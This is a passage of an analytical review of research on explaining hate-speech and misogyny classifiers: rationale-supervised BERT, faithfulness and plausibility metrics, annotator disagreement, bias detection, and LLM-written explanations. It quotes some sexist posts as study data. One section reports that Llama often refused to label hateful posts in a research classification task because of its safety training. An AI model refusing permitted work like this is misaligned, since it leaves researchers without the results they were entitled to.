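Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, had far more success with a different penalty. In slightly simplified form, their training error is

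$$L = L_{\text{label}} + \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i - r_i)^2$$

Here n is the number of words in the post, a_i is the share of attention on word i, and r_i is 1 if at least half of the annotators who highlighted words in the post highlighted word i, and 0 otherwise. The weight α was 10 in the main experiment, and the penalty applied only to offensive and hateful posts.

*Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, May 2026) compares the two methods and several variants. The table adds plain BERT and the LIME highlights from Mathew and colleagues' results.

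| Classifier | Source of highlights | Accuracy | IoU-F1 | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | Attention | 0.690 | 0.130 | 0.447 | 0.057 |
| BERT trained on averaged highlights | Attention | 0.698 | 0.120 | 0.424 | 0.160 |
| BERT trained on averaged highlights | LIME | 0.698 | 0.112 | 0.500 | 0.004 |
| BERT trained on majority highlights | Attention | 0.696 | 0.539 | 0.417 | −0.013 |

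When the explanations came from attention, IoU-F1 was 0.120 with one training method and 0.539 with the other, while accuracy stayed at about 0.70 and comprehensiveness barely changed. Muscato and colleagues' figures for both methods are identical to those in the original papers, so they aren't an independent replication. Both classifiers were also trained on human highlights. Eilertsen and colleagues tested training without the highlights by setting α to zero, which gave an IoU-F1 of 0.019 and an accuracy of 68.4%. With α at 10, the figures were 0.537 and 69.5%.

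So one classifier's highlights can match people's more than four times as well as another's without its label depending any more on the highlighted words. The comprehensiveness scores don't support the conclusion that the newer classifier learned to label posts for human reasons, though the IoU-F1 scores alone might suggest it. The LIME highlights in the third row match people's least and have the highest comprehensiveness of the four.

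Sufficiency improved from 0.160 to −0.013, which means that the newer classifier is, on average, about as confident when given only its highlighted words as when given the whole post. People also highlighted about 94% of those words, so the classifier can apparently reach its labels from words that people consider good grounds. But the older classifier may have been able to do this too, since the words LIME selected for it had a sufficiency of 0.004. The newer training may have changed which words get high attention weights more than it changed which words the label depends on.

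Words can be enough for a label without the label depending heavily on them, probably because hateful posts often contain several cues. If a post has two slurs and the classifier highlights one, that slur alone will support the label, but so will the other if the first is removed. The newer classifier highlights only about 58% of the words that people highlighted, so removing its highlighted words often leaves other cues in the post.

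The training can also improve the highlights without changing much else. BERT has 144 attention heads, components that each weight the words in their own way, and Eilertsen and colleagues trained just one of them. That head contributes to the label, but the other 143 can work as before. When the team tried each of the twelve heads in the same layer, all of them learned the task about equally well. Raising α from 0.05 to 100 increased IoU-F1 from 0.397 to 0.572, while the macro F1 for the labels stayed between 0.67 and 0.69 with no clear trend. These results fit a classifier that learned to highlight as a side task, but they would also fit one that began to base its labels on better reasons without labeling more accurately.

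One example post compares letting in refugees to letting rabid foxes into a chicken coop. After training, the classifier's attention moved to the words of the metaphor, which people had also highlighted. The probability it gave to "hate speech" rose from 7% to 39%, which suggests that the training affected more than the classifier's attention. But the classifier still labelled the post "offensive" instead of "hate speech", the reference label.

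The other variants that Muscato and colleagues tested also gave mixed results. One method hides some of the human highlights and trains BERT to predict them before it learns the labels. Changing how this method represented the highlights and labels raised IoU-F1 from 0.141 to 0.498 while accuracy stayed at 70.4%, but comprehensiveness fell from 0.479 to 0.370 and sufficiency worsened slightly. Across the ten versions in their main HateXplain results, the correlation between IoU-F1 and comprehensiveness works out at about −0.1. The correlation between IoU-F1 and sufficiency is about −0.6, so versions that matched the human highlights better tended to have better sufficiency. Ten versions are too few to establish either correlation, but both are consistent with the mixed result for the two main classifiers.

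These studies measure comprehensiveness by removing the words that each model selects, so 0.424 and 0.417 reflect different deletions. A more direct test would remove the words that people highlighted from the same posts and compare how much confidence each classifier loses.

### When training does change the classifier

Training on highlights can have a larger effect on what a label depends on. *X-MuTeST* (Rehman, Kasu and colleagues, 2026) collected human highlights for posts in English, Hindi and Telugu and trained two multilingual models with and without them. It extracted the models' highlights with LIME, among other methods. LIME's highlights depend on the classifier's output, so a change in attention weights that did not change the labels would not affect them.

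In English, the accuracy of XLM-R, one of the models, rose from 82.2% to 83.5% with the human highlights. Comprehensiveness rose from 0.650 to 0.745 and sufficiency improved from 0.124 to 0.056. IoU-F1 rose only from 0.228 to 0.239, although token-F1 improved more, from 0.389 to 0.467. With LIME, comprehensiveness rose for both models in all three languages, by 0.03 to 0.13, while IoU-F1 never rose by more than 0.016. In Mathew and colleagues' results for BERT with LIME, comprehensiveness likewise rose, from 0.436 to 0.500, while IoU-F1 fell slightly.

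In these experiments, the training seems to have made labels depend more on a few words, while IoU-F1 barely changed. Whether that is an improvement depends on how the classifier uses those words. A classifier that labels every post containing a certain slur as hateful would have excellent comprehensiveness, since deleting the slur would remove its only basis for the label.

Rehman and colleagues also asked three large language models from 2024 to label the posts and list the hateful words. In Hindi, Llama 3.1 had the highest IoU-F1 of any system tested (0.306) but labelled only 51.7% of posts correctly. About two thirds of the Hindi posts are not hateful, so a program that labelled every post "not hateful" would probably have done better. Llama could evidently find the offensive words in hateful posts without being able to tell which posts were hateful.

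The team could not calculate comprehensiveness or sufficiency for these models because the prompts produced a label without a probability. The gap matters because language models are the ones that explain themselves in words. One can still delete the listed words and ask for a new label, but this will not reveal small changes in confidence. Later work on scoring free-text explanations also uses masking.

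### Whose highlights?

The human highlights are an uncertain target because annotators often disagree about which words to highlight. Muscato and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.42 for the labels in HateXplain (Mathew and colleagues reported 0.46) and 0.49 for the highlighted words. Alpha is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict. The words that two annotators highlighted in the same post had an average IoU of 0.54, compared with 0.36 for randomly chosen words. That average is barely above the 0.5 that counts as a match, so many pairs of annotators would fail to match.

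Muscato and colleagues show a post that calls supporters of illegal immigration and "islamic culture refugees" idiots, liberals and globalists. Two annotators labelled it hate speech and highlighted nearly the same words, including "illegal", "immigration" and "islamic". The third labelled it offensive and highlighted "refugees" and "idiot" too, but not "illegal". One of the team's models, trained on the majority's choices, labelled the post hate speech, as the first annotator did, and highlighted exactly the same words. Another, trained to reflect the whole range of annotations, labelled it offensive, as the third annotator did, and highlighted all of that annotator's words plus "illegal".

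People can also agree on a label for different reasons, as Muscato and colleagues note from earlier research on textual inference. Highlights don't show some of these differences. For example, two annotators who both highlight "islamic" and "globalists" may disagree about whether the post attacks Muslims or a political camp. A majority vote combines several people's highlights into one set of words, which may not reflect the reasoning of any of them.

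People agree less about the plausibility of a model's highlights when the hate is implicit. Muscato and colleagues asked five people to rate a model's highlights on 40 posts. For an explicit attack on Muslims, four people rated the highlights' plausibility 4 out of 5 and one rated it 3. The ratings ranged from 1 to 4 for a post suggesting that girls who join the Boy Scouts should bring the boys sandwiches "like real women", which only implies that women exist to serve men. The participants also rated faithfulness by judging whether the label would change without the highlighted words, but they could only guess at this from reading the post.

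Some disagreement comes from unclear instructions. In Rehman and colleagues' project, agreement on highlights was between 61% and 80% in the first rounds. After further guidance sessions, the annotators redid the work and scored 0.81 to 0.85 on a scale similar to Krippendorff's. Their highlights became more consistent, but they may have learned a shared convention for highlighting without agreeing on the reasons for the label.

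The reference labels also contain errors. Eilertsen and colleagues' classifier disagreed with the reference label on 597 of 1,922 test posts. Two researchers reviewed these posts and judged 335 of them to be problem cases, such as posts that insult a group but are labeled "normal". Removing those posts raised accuracy from 69.6% to 81.4%. Some increase was inevitable, because the researchers reviewed only posts where the classifier disagreed with the label, not those where it agreed with a doubtful one. Still, if even half of their judgments are right, a fair number of the classifier answers counted as wrong in this research are defensible.

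### Faithful highlights and biased labels

Faithful highlights would be useful in practice because they might expose a label that depends unfairly on the name of a group. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, using two other datasets of online comments and 16 variants of methods for scoring the importance of words. In each comment, they replaced the named group with another, such as "black" with "white", and measured how much the classifier's confidence in its label changed. They then checked whether the change was larger for comments in which a method had given the group's name a high importance score.

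Some methods did well at finding biased labels. One of the best was occlusion, which masks one word at a time, so a simple masking test can help with this task. But a method's general faithfulness did not predict how well it found biased labels. The table shows results for four of the methods, using BERT and comments that mention race. Its comprehensiveness scores are averages over several amounts of masking and are on a different scale from the HateXplain figures.

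| Method | Comprehensiveness | Correlation with the effect of swapping groups |
|---|---|---|
| DecompX (traces each word's contribution through the network) | 16.08 | 0.40 |
| Occlusion | 13.16 | 0.62 |
| Attention | 4.50 | 0.62 |
| Occlusion, ignoring whether a word raises or lowers confidence | 0.79 | 0.66 |

DecompX was the most faithful method by both comprehensiveness and sufficiency, but attention was better at finding biased labels. Wang and colleagues found no clear link between a method's faithfulness and its ability to find bias, and they suggest two reasons. Faithfulness scores cover all the words of a comment, while bias concerns only the group's name. Faithfulness is also measured by masking words, while their test of bias replaces the name with another group's. A classifier might call a comment hateful only if it names a group, but treat all groups alike. Masking the name would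 then change its confidence a great deal, even though swapping in another group's name would not change it at all.

The methods were also unreliable for choosing the fairest of several classifiers. None consistently did as well as swapping the groups in a separate set of comments and measuring the effect directly, which usually takes less compute too.

Wang and colleagues also prompted Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to list the five words that best accounted for each of its labels. When the list included a group's name, swapping the group changed the model's confidence by 3.55 points on average, compared with 1.49 when it did not. The list therefore carried some information about what affected the label, but the correlation was only 0.10, compared with 0.19 for a simple rule that flagged the half of the comments where a gradient-based method gave the group's name the most weight. When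 prompted directly about whether its labels relied on bias or stereotypes, the model flagged 86 of 4,000, and those were less sensitive to swapping the group than the rest.

### Unequal match across groups

How well a classifier's highlights match people's also depends on which group a post is about. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation—Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert, October 2026) compared eight target groups in HateXplain. It measured the match with AUPRC, which shows how consistently a method scores the human-highlighted words above the other words in a post, with 1 as a perfect score. BERT's average AUPRC was 0.58 on posts about women and 0.47 on posts about refugees. The paper gives the largest gap between groups as 0.08, but these two averages differ by 0.11.

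Training on human highlights did little to narrow the gap between groups. In a comparison of RoBERTa variants, it raised the overall AUPRC from 0.55 to 0.58 but reduced the gap only from 0.058 to 0.052. Training the model to remove information about the target group from its internal representation of the post reduced the gap to 0.036, and combining the two methods reduced it to 0.030.

Differences in the human highlights may partly explain why BERT appears to label posts about refugees for worse reasons than posts about women. One of the three words that annotators highlighted most often in offensive posts is a common insult for women, and almost any classifier will give it a high score. Attacks on refugees may more often depend on a comparison or an insinuation spread over several words. AUPRC also tends to be higher when people highlight a larger share of a post, even if the classifier's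 scores are random. Talukdar and colleagues caution that figures for small groups such as refugees are less certain. They did not run a masking test for each group, so they cannot tell whether a classifier depends on the group's name more for some groups than for others. It could do so even if it matched people's highlights equally well on every group.

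## The 2024 misogyny experiment in Italian and English

Highlighted words can't show whether a model has worked out what a post implies. A free-text explanation can at least state the implied claim, and a model that writes the claim before its label can use it to choose the label. Muti, Ruggeri and colleagues (2024), in *Language is Scary when Over-Analyzed*, tested two language models in this way on implicitly misogynistic posts and checked 300 of the explanations by hand. They concluded that the models mostly drew on "internalized common stereotypes about women" and did little reasoning from the posts. Some of their evidence is sound, but several figures are inconsistent with each other, and the design can't separate stereotypes from other causes of error.

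### The unstated step in a post

Muti and colleagues treat an implicit post as an argument with a missing step. In Toulmin's theory, a speaker makes a claim, supports it with a reason, and relies on a warrant, a general statement that links the reason to the claim. The hiring post can be laid out like this:

| Part | Content | Stated in the post? |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | The people hired would be women | Yes |
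| Claim | Hiring them would lower our standards | Presupposed |
| Warrant | Women are less qualified than men | No |

The claim follows from the reason only with the warrant, so a reader who accepts the argument has to supply it. Another of the team's examples is "I can't stand women talking about football". Taken literally, this expresses a personal dislike, but it becomes a generalisation about women if the speaker's reason is that football is for men.

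In this scheme, the implied statement is the warrant of the *poster's* argument. In the experiment, the model had to give only this warrant, not the rule it used to get from the warrant to the label.

### The posts

For Italian, Muti collected 1,120 Facebook comments between November 2023 and January 2024. They were replies to news articles about women or to posts on community pages known to tolerate misogyny, and about 70% came from the pages of two national newspapers, *La Repubblica* and *Il Messaggero*. The comments average 19 tokens (words or pieces of words), and none of the collection's most distinctive words are slurs. Three master's students each wrote out the implied assumptions of 50 comments by completing the sentence "This comment is sexist because it implies that ...". A student of gender studies and criminology wrote a second version for 75 of these comments.

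The English set has 2,409 posts about women or feminists, nearly all from the Social Bias Inference Corpus and 65 from Latent Hatred, with the implied statements those datasets already contained. The team tried to remove posts with explicit slurs against women, but *RAGing Against Misogyny* (Crescenzi, Muti and colleagues, 2026), which reuses both sets, warns that the English one still contains slurs and many openly sexist jokes of the "what's the difference between a woman and ..." kind. The Italian comments are also harder because many of them make sense only next to the article they reply to, and the 2024 prompts contained only the comment.

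Every post in both sets is misogynistic, so recall is the only available score for the labels. A program that answered "yes" to every post would have a recall of 100%.

### Labels with and without an explanation

The team tested the instruction-following versions of two small models, Meta's Llama3-8B and Mistral AI's Mistral-7B, which have about eight and seven billion parameters. In the first prompt, the team asked only whether the text was misogynous. In the second, it asked for the implied assumptions and then for a label based on them. In the third, it asked the model to explain the claim and the warrant step by step and then give a label based on the warrant. The team used each prompt both without examples and with a few worked examples. The table gives recall in per cent.

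| Prompt | Llama, Italian | Llama, English | Mistral, Italian | Mistral, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only, no examples | 58.8 | 60.9 | 5.0 | 31.9 |
| Label only, with examples | 73.8 | 71.9 | 25.9 | 41.6 |
| Assumption first, no examples | 54.2 | 44.8 | 5.0 | 25.9 |
| Assumption first, with examples | 48.0 | 61.6 | 46.1 | 68.5 |
| Warrant first, no examples | 55.7 | 45.2 | 34.6 | 37.4 |
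| Warrant first, with examples | 72.5 | 59.4 | 55.6 | 60.4 |

Two older classifiers fine-tuned for the task did worse than most of these. A BERT model trained on HateXplain detected 34.2% of the English posts, and an Italian counterpart detected 38.0% of the Italian ones.

Llama had its best recall in both languages when it gave no explanation. Mistral showed the opposite pattern, and with examples its recall in Italian more than doubled when it had to produce a warrant. These results are not enough to conclude either that explaining helps a weaker model or that it hurts a stronger one.

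Mistral's improvement may come from the examples in its prompts. The label-only prompt has three misogynistic posts and three harmless ones. The English prompts that ask for an assumption or a warrant have three examples, all misogynistic, and the Italian ones follow the same pattern. A model given only "yes" examples may well answer "yes" more often whatever it has inferred, and on these data every extra "yes" counts as a success. Without examples, asking for a warrant still raised Mistral's recall in Italian from 5.0% to 34.6%, so the request itself seems to have had some effect. In English it added only 5.5 points, and asking for an assumption lowered recall.

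Llama's losses in English have a different explanation. The model often refused to answer, because its safety training made it wary of hateful text, and Muti and colleagues counted a refusal as "not misogynistic". In an appendix they counted refusals as "misogynistic" instead. The difference between the two scores gives the share of refusals, and from that one can work out Llama's recall on the posts it did answer:

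$$\text{recall when answering} = \frac{R_{\text{error}}}{1 - (R_{\text{hit}} - R_{\text{error}})}$$

Here R_error is recall with refusals counted as errors and R_hit is recall with refusals counted as correct.

| Llama, English, with examples | Refusals as errors (%) | Refusals as correct (%) | Implied refusals (%) | Recall when answering (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 71.9 | 82.7 | 10.8 | 80.6 |
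| Assumption first | 61.6 | 91.4 | 29.8 | 87.7 |
| Warrant first | 59.4 | 84.1 | 24.7 | 78.9 |

On the posts it answered, Llama did best with the assumption prompt and about equally well with the other two. The comparison is rough because Llama answered a different selection of posts with each prompt and may have refused the most blatant ones. The English figures mainly show that longer questions about hateful text triggered more refusals, and they are not good evidence that explaining made Llama worse at recognising misogyny.

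Llama usually didn't explain its labels under the assumption prompt either. It wrote an assumption for just 87 Italian and 71 English posts. The 71 posts are 3% of the English set, so nearly all the labels behind its English recall of 61.6% came without an assumption. In Italian, where Llama never refused, recall fell from 73.8% without an explanation to 48.0% with the assumption prompt. The different wording or examples must have caused most of that fall, since Llama usually wrote no reasoning that could have caused it. With the warrant prompt, its Italian recall was 72.5%, almost the same as without an explanation.

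### How closely the explanations match people's

Muti and colleagues first compared the explanations with human ones automatically, using two standard measures. BLEU, which researchers developed for machine translation, counts how many of the model's sequences of one to four words also occur in the human text. It takes the geometric mean of the four proportions and penalises texts that are too short. It is sensitive to wording and nearly blind to meaning. If the human text is "women are less qualified than men", then "men are less qualified than women" scores

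$$\left(\tfrac{6}{6} \times \tfrac{3}{5} \times \tfrac{2}{4} \times \tfrac{1}{3}\right)^{1/4} \approx 0.56$$

although it makes the opposite claim. "Female candidates are worse at the job", a fair paraphrase, shares no two-word sequence with the human text and scores zero.

BERTScore is meant to fix this by comparing meanings. A language model turns every word into a vector that depends on its context. Each word of one text is then paired with the most similar word of the other. With m for the model's words and h for the human's,

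$$P = \frac{1}{|m|}\sum_{i \in m}\max_{j \in h}\cos(m_i, h_j), \qquad R = \frac{1}{|h|}\sum_{j \in h}\max_{i \in m}\cos(m_i, h_j)$$

and the score is the F1 of the two. In English, every combination of model and prompt that the team scored came out between 0.81 and 0.83. They took this to mean that the explanations were aligned with the ones people wrote. In Italian the scores were 0.57 to 0.60.

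These scores are less impressive than they look, because raw BERTScores for English cluster near the top of the scale. With the usual settings, even unrelated sentences can score around 0.8. The standard software also uses different language models for English and Italian by default, so the gap between the two languages may partly reflect a difference in scale. The best comparison is with how well people match each other, which the team measured for Italian. The students' assumptions, compared with the gender-studies student's, had a BERTScore of 0.685, well above the models' scores.

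Llama's English warrants had a BLEU score of 0.871, which on a scale from 0 to 1 would mean that they repeated the human statements almost word for word. *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Muti's doctoral thesis (2025), reports the same experiment and adds ROUGE-L, a measure based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. The same warrants scored 0.060 on ROUGE-L. The two results are very hard to reconcile unless the BLEU score is a percentage, as some software reports it, in which case 0.871 means practically no overlap. That would fit Muti's observation that the models were wordier than the annotators and phrased things very differently. It would also remove the evidence that Llama chose the same words as people.

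### What the manual check found

The team then read 150 Italian explanations from Llama with warrants and 150 English explanations from Mistral with implied assumptions, the set-ups they considered best for each language. Because the two samples differ in language, source, model and prompt, comparing them can't show which of these made the Italian posts harder.

The reviewers found 35% of the Italian warrants correct. For English, the 2024 paper states that 50% of the valid assumptions led to a correct label and 52% of the correct assumptions led to a wrong one, which is impossible because the two shares add up to more than 100%. Muti's thesis gives consistent figures, in which 52% of all the English assumptions were correct and 50% were correct and also led to the correct label. Mistral's English assumptions could therefore have a BERTScore of 0.82 even with nearly half of them wrong.

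In the thesis, a warrant counted as correct if it was a valid reading of the post, even if other readings were also valid, so "correct" means plausible but not necessarily faithful. However, the prompts asked for the explanation before the label, so the explanation could have influenced the label.

### Seven kinds of error

Muti and colleagues sorted the faulty outputs into seven types.

| Type of error | Italian | English |
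|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm or irony | 2 | 26 |
| Metaphor and figurative language | 14 | 1 |
| Wrong translation | 10 | – |
| Opposite intention | 12 | 9 |
| Denial of misogyny | 3 | 4 |
| Missing reference | 17 | 0 |
| Wrong inference | 42 | 34 |
| Total | 100 | 74 |

In most of the English irony errors, the model read a joke literally. In one post, a husband complains that his wife gets angry at her pet name, "sandwich making machine". The model's explanation was that the text describes a personal interaction and makes no generalisation about women. The figurative errors are similar but mostly Italian. In one comment, "they" would fight over a stuffed animal placed between them, and the model inferred that men argue easily. The model sometimes misread the language itself, as when it interpreted "La lagna di mezzanotte", roughly "the midnight moaner", as a remark about witches and the witching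 hour.

A missing reference means that the model failed to identify who or what the comment was about. One commenter wrote "Pozzi was better, she didn't sing but... the job was the same". Moana Pozzi was a famous Italian porn actress, so the comment insults a singer by implying that she does sex work. The model's explanation was that Pozzi is a better singer than the other woman. Inferring the insult probably requires knowing who Pozzi was, and the model's input didn't include the article that would have identified the singer. Muti adds comments that leave out a word rather than a person's identity, such as "Escile" ("get them out"), where "them" means breasts.

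"Opposite intention" covers explanations that reverse the point of a post. The paper's example is doubtful. For "good girls don't get raped", the model wrote that women have control over whether or not they get raped. That claim is false and offensive, but it fairly states what the post implies. The thesis replaces this example with a clearer one, in which the model inferred from a joke about gay people and AIDS that the LGBTQ+ community can achieve great things together. This is a real failure, though the post isn't about women and shouldn't have been in the dataset.

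Wrong inference is the largest and vaguest type, since the team used it for everything that fit no other type. The paper illustrates it with a joke in which a man says that his ex got hit by a bus and that he lost his job as a bus driver. The model answered that the text makes no assumptions about women. Many readers would agree, since the joke doesn't specify the ex's gender.

The seven cases of denial of misogyny matter most for whether explanations track labels. In these rare cases, the reviewers judged that the model had explained the misogyny correctly but then labelled the post non-misogynistic. The example is a post asking whether makeup gives women an unfair advantage in attractiveness and so creates inequality. The model's assumption was that "Women are judged and valued primarily based on their physical appearance." A feminist could say the same thing as a complaint about how society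 treats women, whereas the post comes closer to claiming that women are the privileged sex. If the model treated this sentence as describing an injustice, the non-misogynistic label was consistent with it. The other six cases may be clearer, but in this one the model seems to have got the explanation slightly wrong rather than contradicted a correct one.

### Recounting the results

The error table allows a check on the percentages if each faulty output appears under only one type. In Italian, 3 of the 100 errors were denials, which had correct explanations. That leaves 97 wrong explanations and 53 correct ones out of 150, or 35%, as the team reported. In English, 4 of the 74 errors were denials, which leaves 70 wrong explanations and 80 correct ones, or 53%, against a reported 52%. Both the explanation and the label were correct for 50 posts in Italian (33%, reported as 32%) and 76 in English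 (51%, reported as 50%). The differences amount to one or two posts, and the thesis's wording is clearly the right one.

The recount does not support the paper's claim that *all* the correct Italian labels had wrong reasons. If about a third of the warrants were correct and led to the correct label, then about 50 correct labels had right reasons, at least in the sense that their warrants were plausible. The thesis repeats the claim next to the figure that contradicts it.

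Neither version breaks down the labels of the posts with wrong explanations, but one can estimate the breakdown by assuming that recall in each sample matched recall in the full dataset (72.5% and 68.5%).

| Explanation and label, out of 150 | Italian (Llama, warrants) | English (Mistral, assumptions) |
|---|---|---|
| Right explanation, right label | 50 | 76 |
| Right explanation, wrong label | 3 | 4 |
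| Wrong explanation, right label (estimated) | 59 | 27 |
| Wrong explanation, wrong label (estimated) | 38 | 43 |

On these estimates, 54% of the correct Italian labels and 26% of the correct English ones came with a wrong explanation. The paper's figure for English is 37%, which is close to the share of wrong explanations that came with a correct label (27 of 70, or 39%). The team may have swapped the two quantities. The same swap doesn't explain the Italian claim, because it would require all 97 wrong explanations to have come with correct labels, which would put recall in the sample at 98%.

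Correct labels often came with wrong explanations, at least in Italian, where this seems to be true of more than half of them. The team was right to warn that good classification scores don't guarantee good explanations. But their conclusion that explanations and labels are poorly related doesn't hold, because a correct explanation was a good sign that the label was correct. When the explanation was right, the label was right about 95% of the time in both languages. When the explanation was wrong, the label was right an estimated 61% of the time in Italian and 39% in English.

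It is harder to settle whether this was also a sign of good reasoning. The pattern would be expected if the models used the warrants they wrote, but it could also arise if some posts were easier, so that a crude cue was enough to get the label right and a stock phrase was enough to get the warrant right. To tell these possibilities apart, someone would have to change a warrant before the model gave its label and see whether the label changed too.

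### When explaining reverses a correct label

The researchers read 50 Italian and 50 English posts that Llama had labelled correctly when prompted only for a label but incorrectly when prompted to reason first. In many of them, Llama's reasoning treated a remark about a woman as a remark about people in general. One Italian comment reads "Today you are happy anorexic liar", with "anorexic" in the feminine form, "anoressica". Llama's reasoning was that anorexia and lying are both negative, that anorexia affects men as well as women, and that the text is therefore not misogynistic.

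Here the explanation probably affected the label, since its last step leads directly to the wrong answer and Llama had given the right one without the reasoning. If so, the explanation was faithful but the reasoning was bad. The basis for the earlier, unexplained label remains unknown. It may have depended on recognizing that the insult was aimed at a woman, or on two harsh words near a feminine ending.

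These posts can't show that reasoning does more harm than good, because the team picked only labels that had changed for the worse. Llama's Italian recall was 1.3 points lower with warrants than without them, a net loss of about 15 posts out of 1,120. If the 50 Italian cases came from that comparison, at least 35 other labels must have changed for the better, and they would be just as informative. Some labels may also have changed by chance, as they often do when the wording of a prompt changes.

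### Did the models rely on stereotypes?

The claim about internalised stereotypes rests on the errors labelled "wrong inference". In Muti's best example, Llama derived the warrant that women are more emotional than men from the statement "their partner choices are quite questionable". Nothing in the statement is about emotion, so the model most likely supplied a stereotype about women.

Few of the other published errors are like this. "Men argue easily", the witching hour, Pozzi's singing and the wife's pet name contain no stereotype about women. In each case the model missed a sexist claim, whereas a model that relied on stereotypes would tend to produce sexist claims too readily. In Italian, translation, figurative language and missing references account for 41 of the 97 wrong explanations. In English, irony accounts for 26 of 70. Stereotypes may explain part of the remainder, but the paper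 has no count of how many wrong inferences contained one.

A model that relies on stereotypes will often be right on these data, because misogynistic posts express common stereotypes about women. Evidence of this reliance should therefore appear among the correct explanations, which the error analysis leaves out. A fair test needs harmless posts on the same topics, such as one that praises a firm for hiring more women, but neither dataset contains any. A model that relies on the stereotype that women are less qualified would attribute that stereotype to these posts too.

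Muti, Emmery and colleagues later looked for a related shortcut in nine models, eight small open ones and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, in *The "r" in "woman" stands for rights* (2025). The models had to choose which of 13 "social dynamics", such as victim blaming or beauty standards, a post expressed. When given no examples or guidelines, GPT-4o-mini did best, but its macro F1 against human choices was only 0.134 in English and 0.216 in Italian, compared with less than 0.08 for random guessing. People found the task difficult too. In a pilot, agreement between annotators was 0.46 in English and 0.34 in Italian, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

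The models seemed to choose categories by matching words. One labelled the Italian for "You can't blame them for being stupid" as victim blaming, probably because the words for "blame" and "blaming" share a root. Another post, about "the next girl to reject me", was labelled as rejection of feminism. These are convincing examples of a shortcut, but matching words requires no belief about women. The audit's word counts are weaker evidence because posts containing "feminist" often do express hostility to feminism, so a careful reader would produce some of the same matches.

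The audit also compared GPT-4o-mini's categories with its free-text explanations, which the 2024 paper had not done. The model described the intent of 100 posts in each language before choosing categories, and the researchers judged both the descriptions and the categories.

| GPT-4o-mini, out of 100 posts | English | Italian |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation right, a category right | 57 | 46 |
| Explanation right, category wrong | 19 | 16 |
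| Explanation wrong, a category right | 7 | 15 |
| Both wrong | 17 | 23 |

The explanations were right for 76 English and 62 Italian posts, more often than in 2024, although the samples and the standard of judgment differ. In both languages, about three quarters of the right explanations came with a right category, compared with 29% and 39% of the wrong ones. Right explanations and right categories therefore tended to occur together here too, but there were exceptions. For one post, which greets a feminist and then announces a court date, the model chose an acceptable category but missed the implication that feminists make false accusations. Another 19 English posts had a right explanation but a category marked wrong, though the researchers concede that 7 of those categories were defensible. Many of the explanations they accepted were so general that it was unclear whether the model had found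 what was objectionable in the post.

### Supplying background knowledge

If missing knowledge caused many of the errors, supplying it should help. Muti and colleagues suggested that a model with information about who Pozzi was would probably have interpreted the insult correctly.

Background notes modestly improved labels in a test that included harmless posts. Brook and Markov (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection*, had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash write a short background note for each tweet in Latent Hatred, about 62% of which are not hateful. They converted each tweet and its note into separate vectors and trained a small classifier on both. It reached a macro F1 of 0.75, compared with 0.72 for the tweet alone. Looking up the people and places named in each tweet on Wikipedia lowered the score to 0.70, as did having Gemini label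 the tweets directly, without training. The prompt for the notes didn't mention hate speech but asked for implicit meanings and rhetorical devices, so some of the improvement may come from Gemini's interpretation of the tweet rather than from facts about the world.

Crescenzi and colleagues returned to the misogyny data with Llama-3.1-8B, a slightly newer version of the 2024 model. They first gave it the headline that each Italian comment replied to. Recall rose from 77.1% to 89.1% with English instructions and from 83.8% to 86.5% with Italian ones. They then added passages retrieved from Wikipedia, a dictionary of slang, or two books on misogyny and anti-feminism. The books gave the best Italian recall, at 92.3%.

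The fact that every post is misogynistic is still a serious problem, as one result shows. When given Wikipedia passages, the one-billion-parameter version of Llama reached 94.9% on the Italian comments, more than the best result of the model eight times its size. The smaller model is unlikely to have understood the comments better. Passages about murdered women and feminism may simply have made it more likely to answer "yes".

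The explanations are more informative. Two of the researchers rated each one from 0 to 2 without knowing which system had written it. The scale measures whether the post and the retrieved passage support the explanation, which is closer to truth than to faithfulness, the researchers' term for it. In Italian, the average was 0.59 with the headline alone, 0.66 with Wikipedia, 0.77 with slang and 0.93 with the books. The 0.59 average confirms the main surviving result of 2024. With the headline alone, the model labelled nearly nine in ten comments correctly, but its explanations averaged less than a third of the maximum score.

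Raters also preferred the explanations based on retrieved text, by 88 cases to 18 in Italian and 86 to 27 in English. That comparison favors retrieval, because raters could choose from up to three such explanations but only one without retrieval. When each source is counted separately, raters chose explanations based on the books 41% of the time in Italian and those without retrieval 22% of the time. In English, the figures were 54% and 46%.

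One success concerns a comment about Elena Cecchettin, who spoke out against patriarchy after her sister Giulia's ex-boyfriend murdered Giulia in November 2023. The commenter wrote that silence is dignified and that "the show must go on". Without retrieval, the model's explanation was that women are exploited to attract an audience. With the Wikipedia article, its explanation was that women who speak publicly about their suffering are not dignified, which is much closer to the intended meaning. But the team also sorted the improved Italian explanations by which of the seven error types retrieval had fixed. They counted nine wrong inferences, six opposite intentions and no missing references, even though they use the Cecchettin comment to illustrate missing references. Supplying the relevant facts seems to have helped less directly than the Pozzi example would lead one to expect.

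The model could also receive the right fact through retrieval and still draw the wrong inference. One English post mocks the idea that a woman could be "forever alone", on the incel assumption that women can always find a partner. The model received the correct definition of the post's slang word for women and labelled the post correctly, but its explanation was about promiscuity.

In English, adding passages from the books to the prompt made the model miss many more misogynistic posts, with recall over the whole English set falling from 96.6% to 72.3%. Its explanations of what such posts imply were rated about the same, at 1.36 with the passages and 1.35 without them, though the ratings cover only a sample of 100 posts. Other parts of the prompt also changed when the passages were added, so the passages may not have caused the drop in recall.

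## GPT-3 and ChatGPT explanations judged by readers

Muti and colleagues judged explanations against their own readings of the posts. Two studies from 2023 instead asked ordinary readers how clear or convincing they found explanations from GPT-3 and an early version of ChatGPT. The readers rated many of the explanations fairly highly. Such ratings measure plausibility, but one of the studies also tested whether a model could argue just as convincingly for the wrong label.

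### Explanations for a label given in advance

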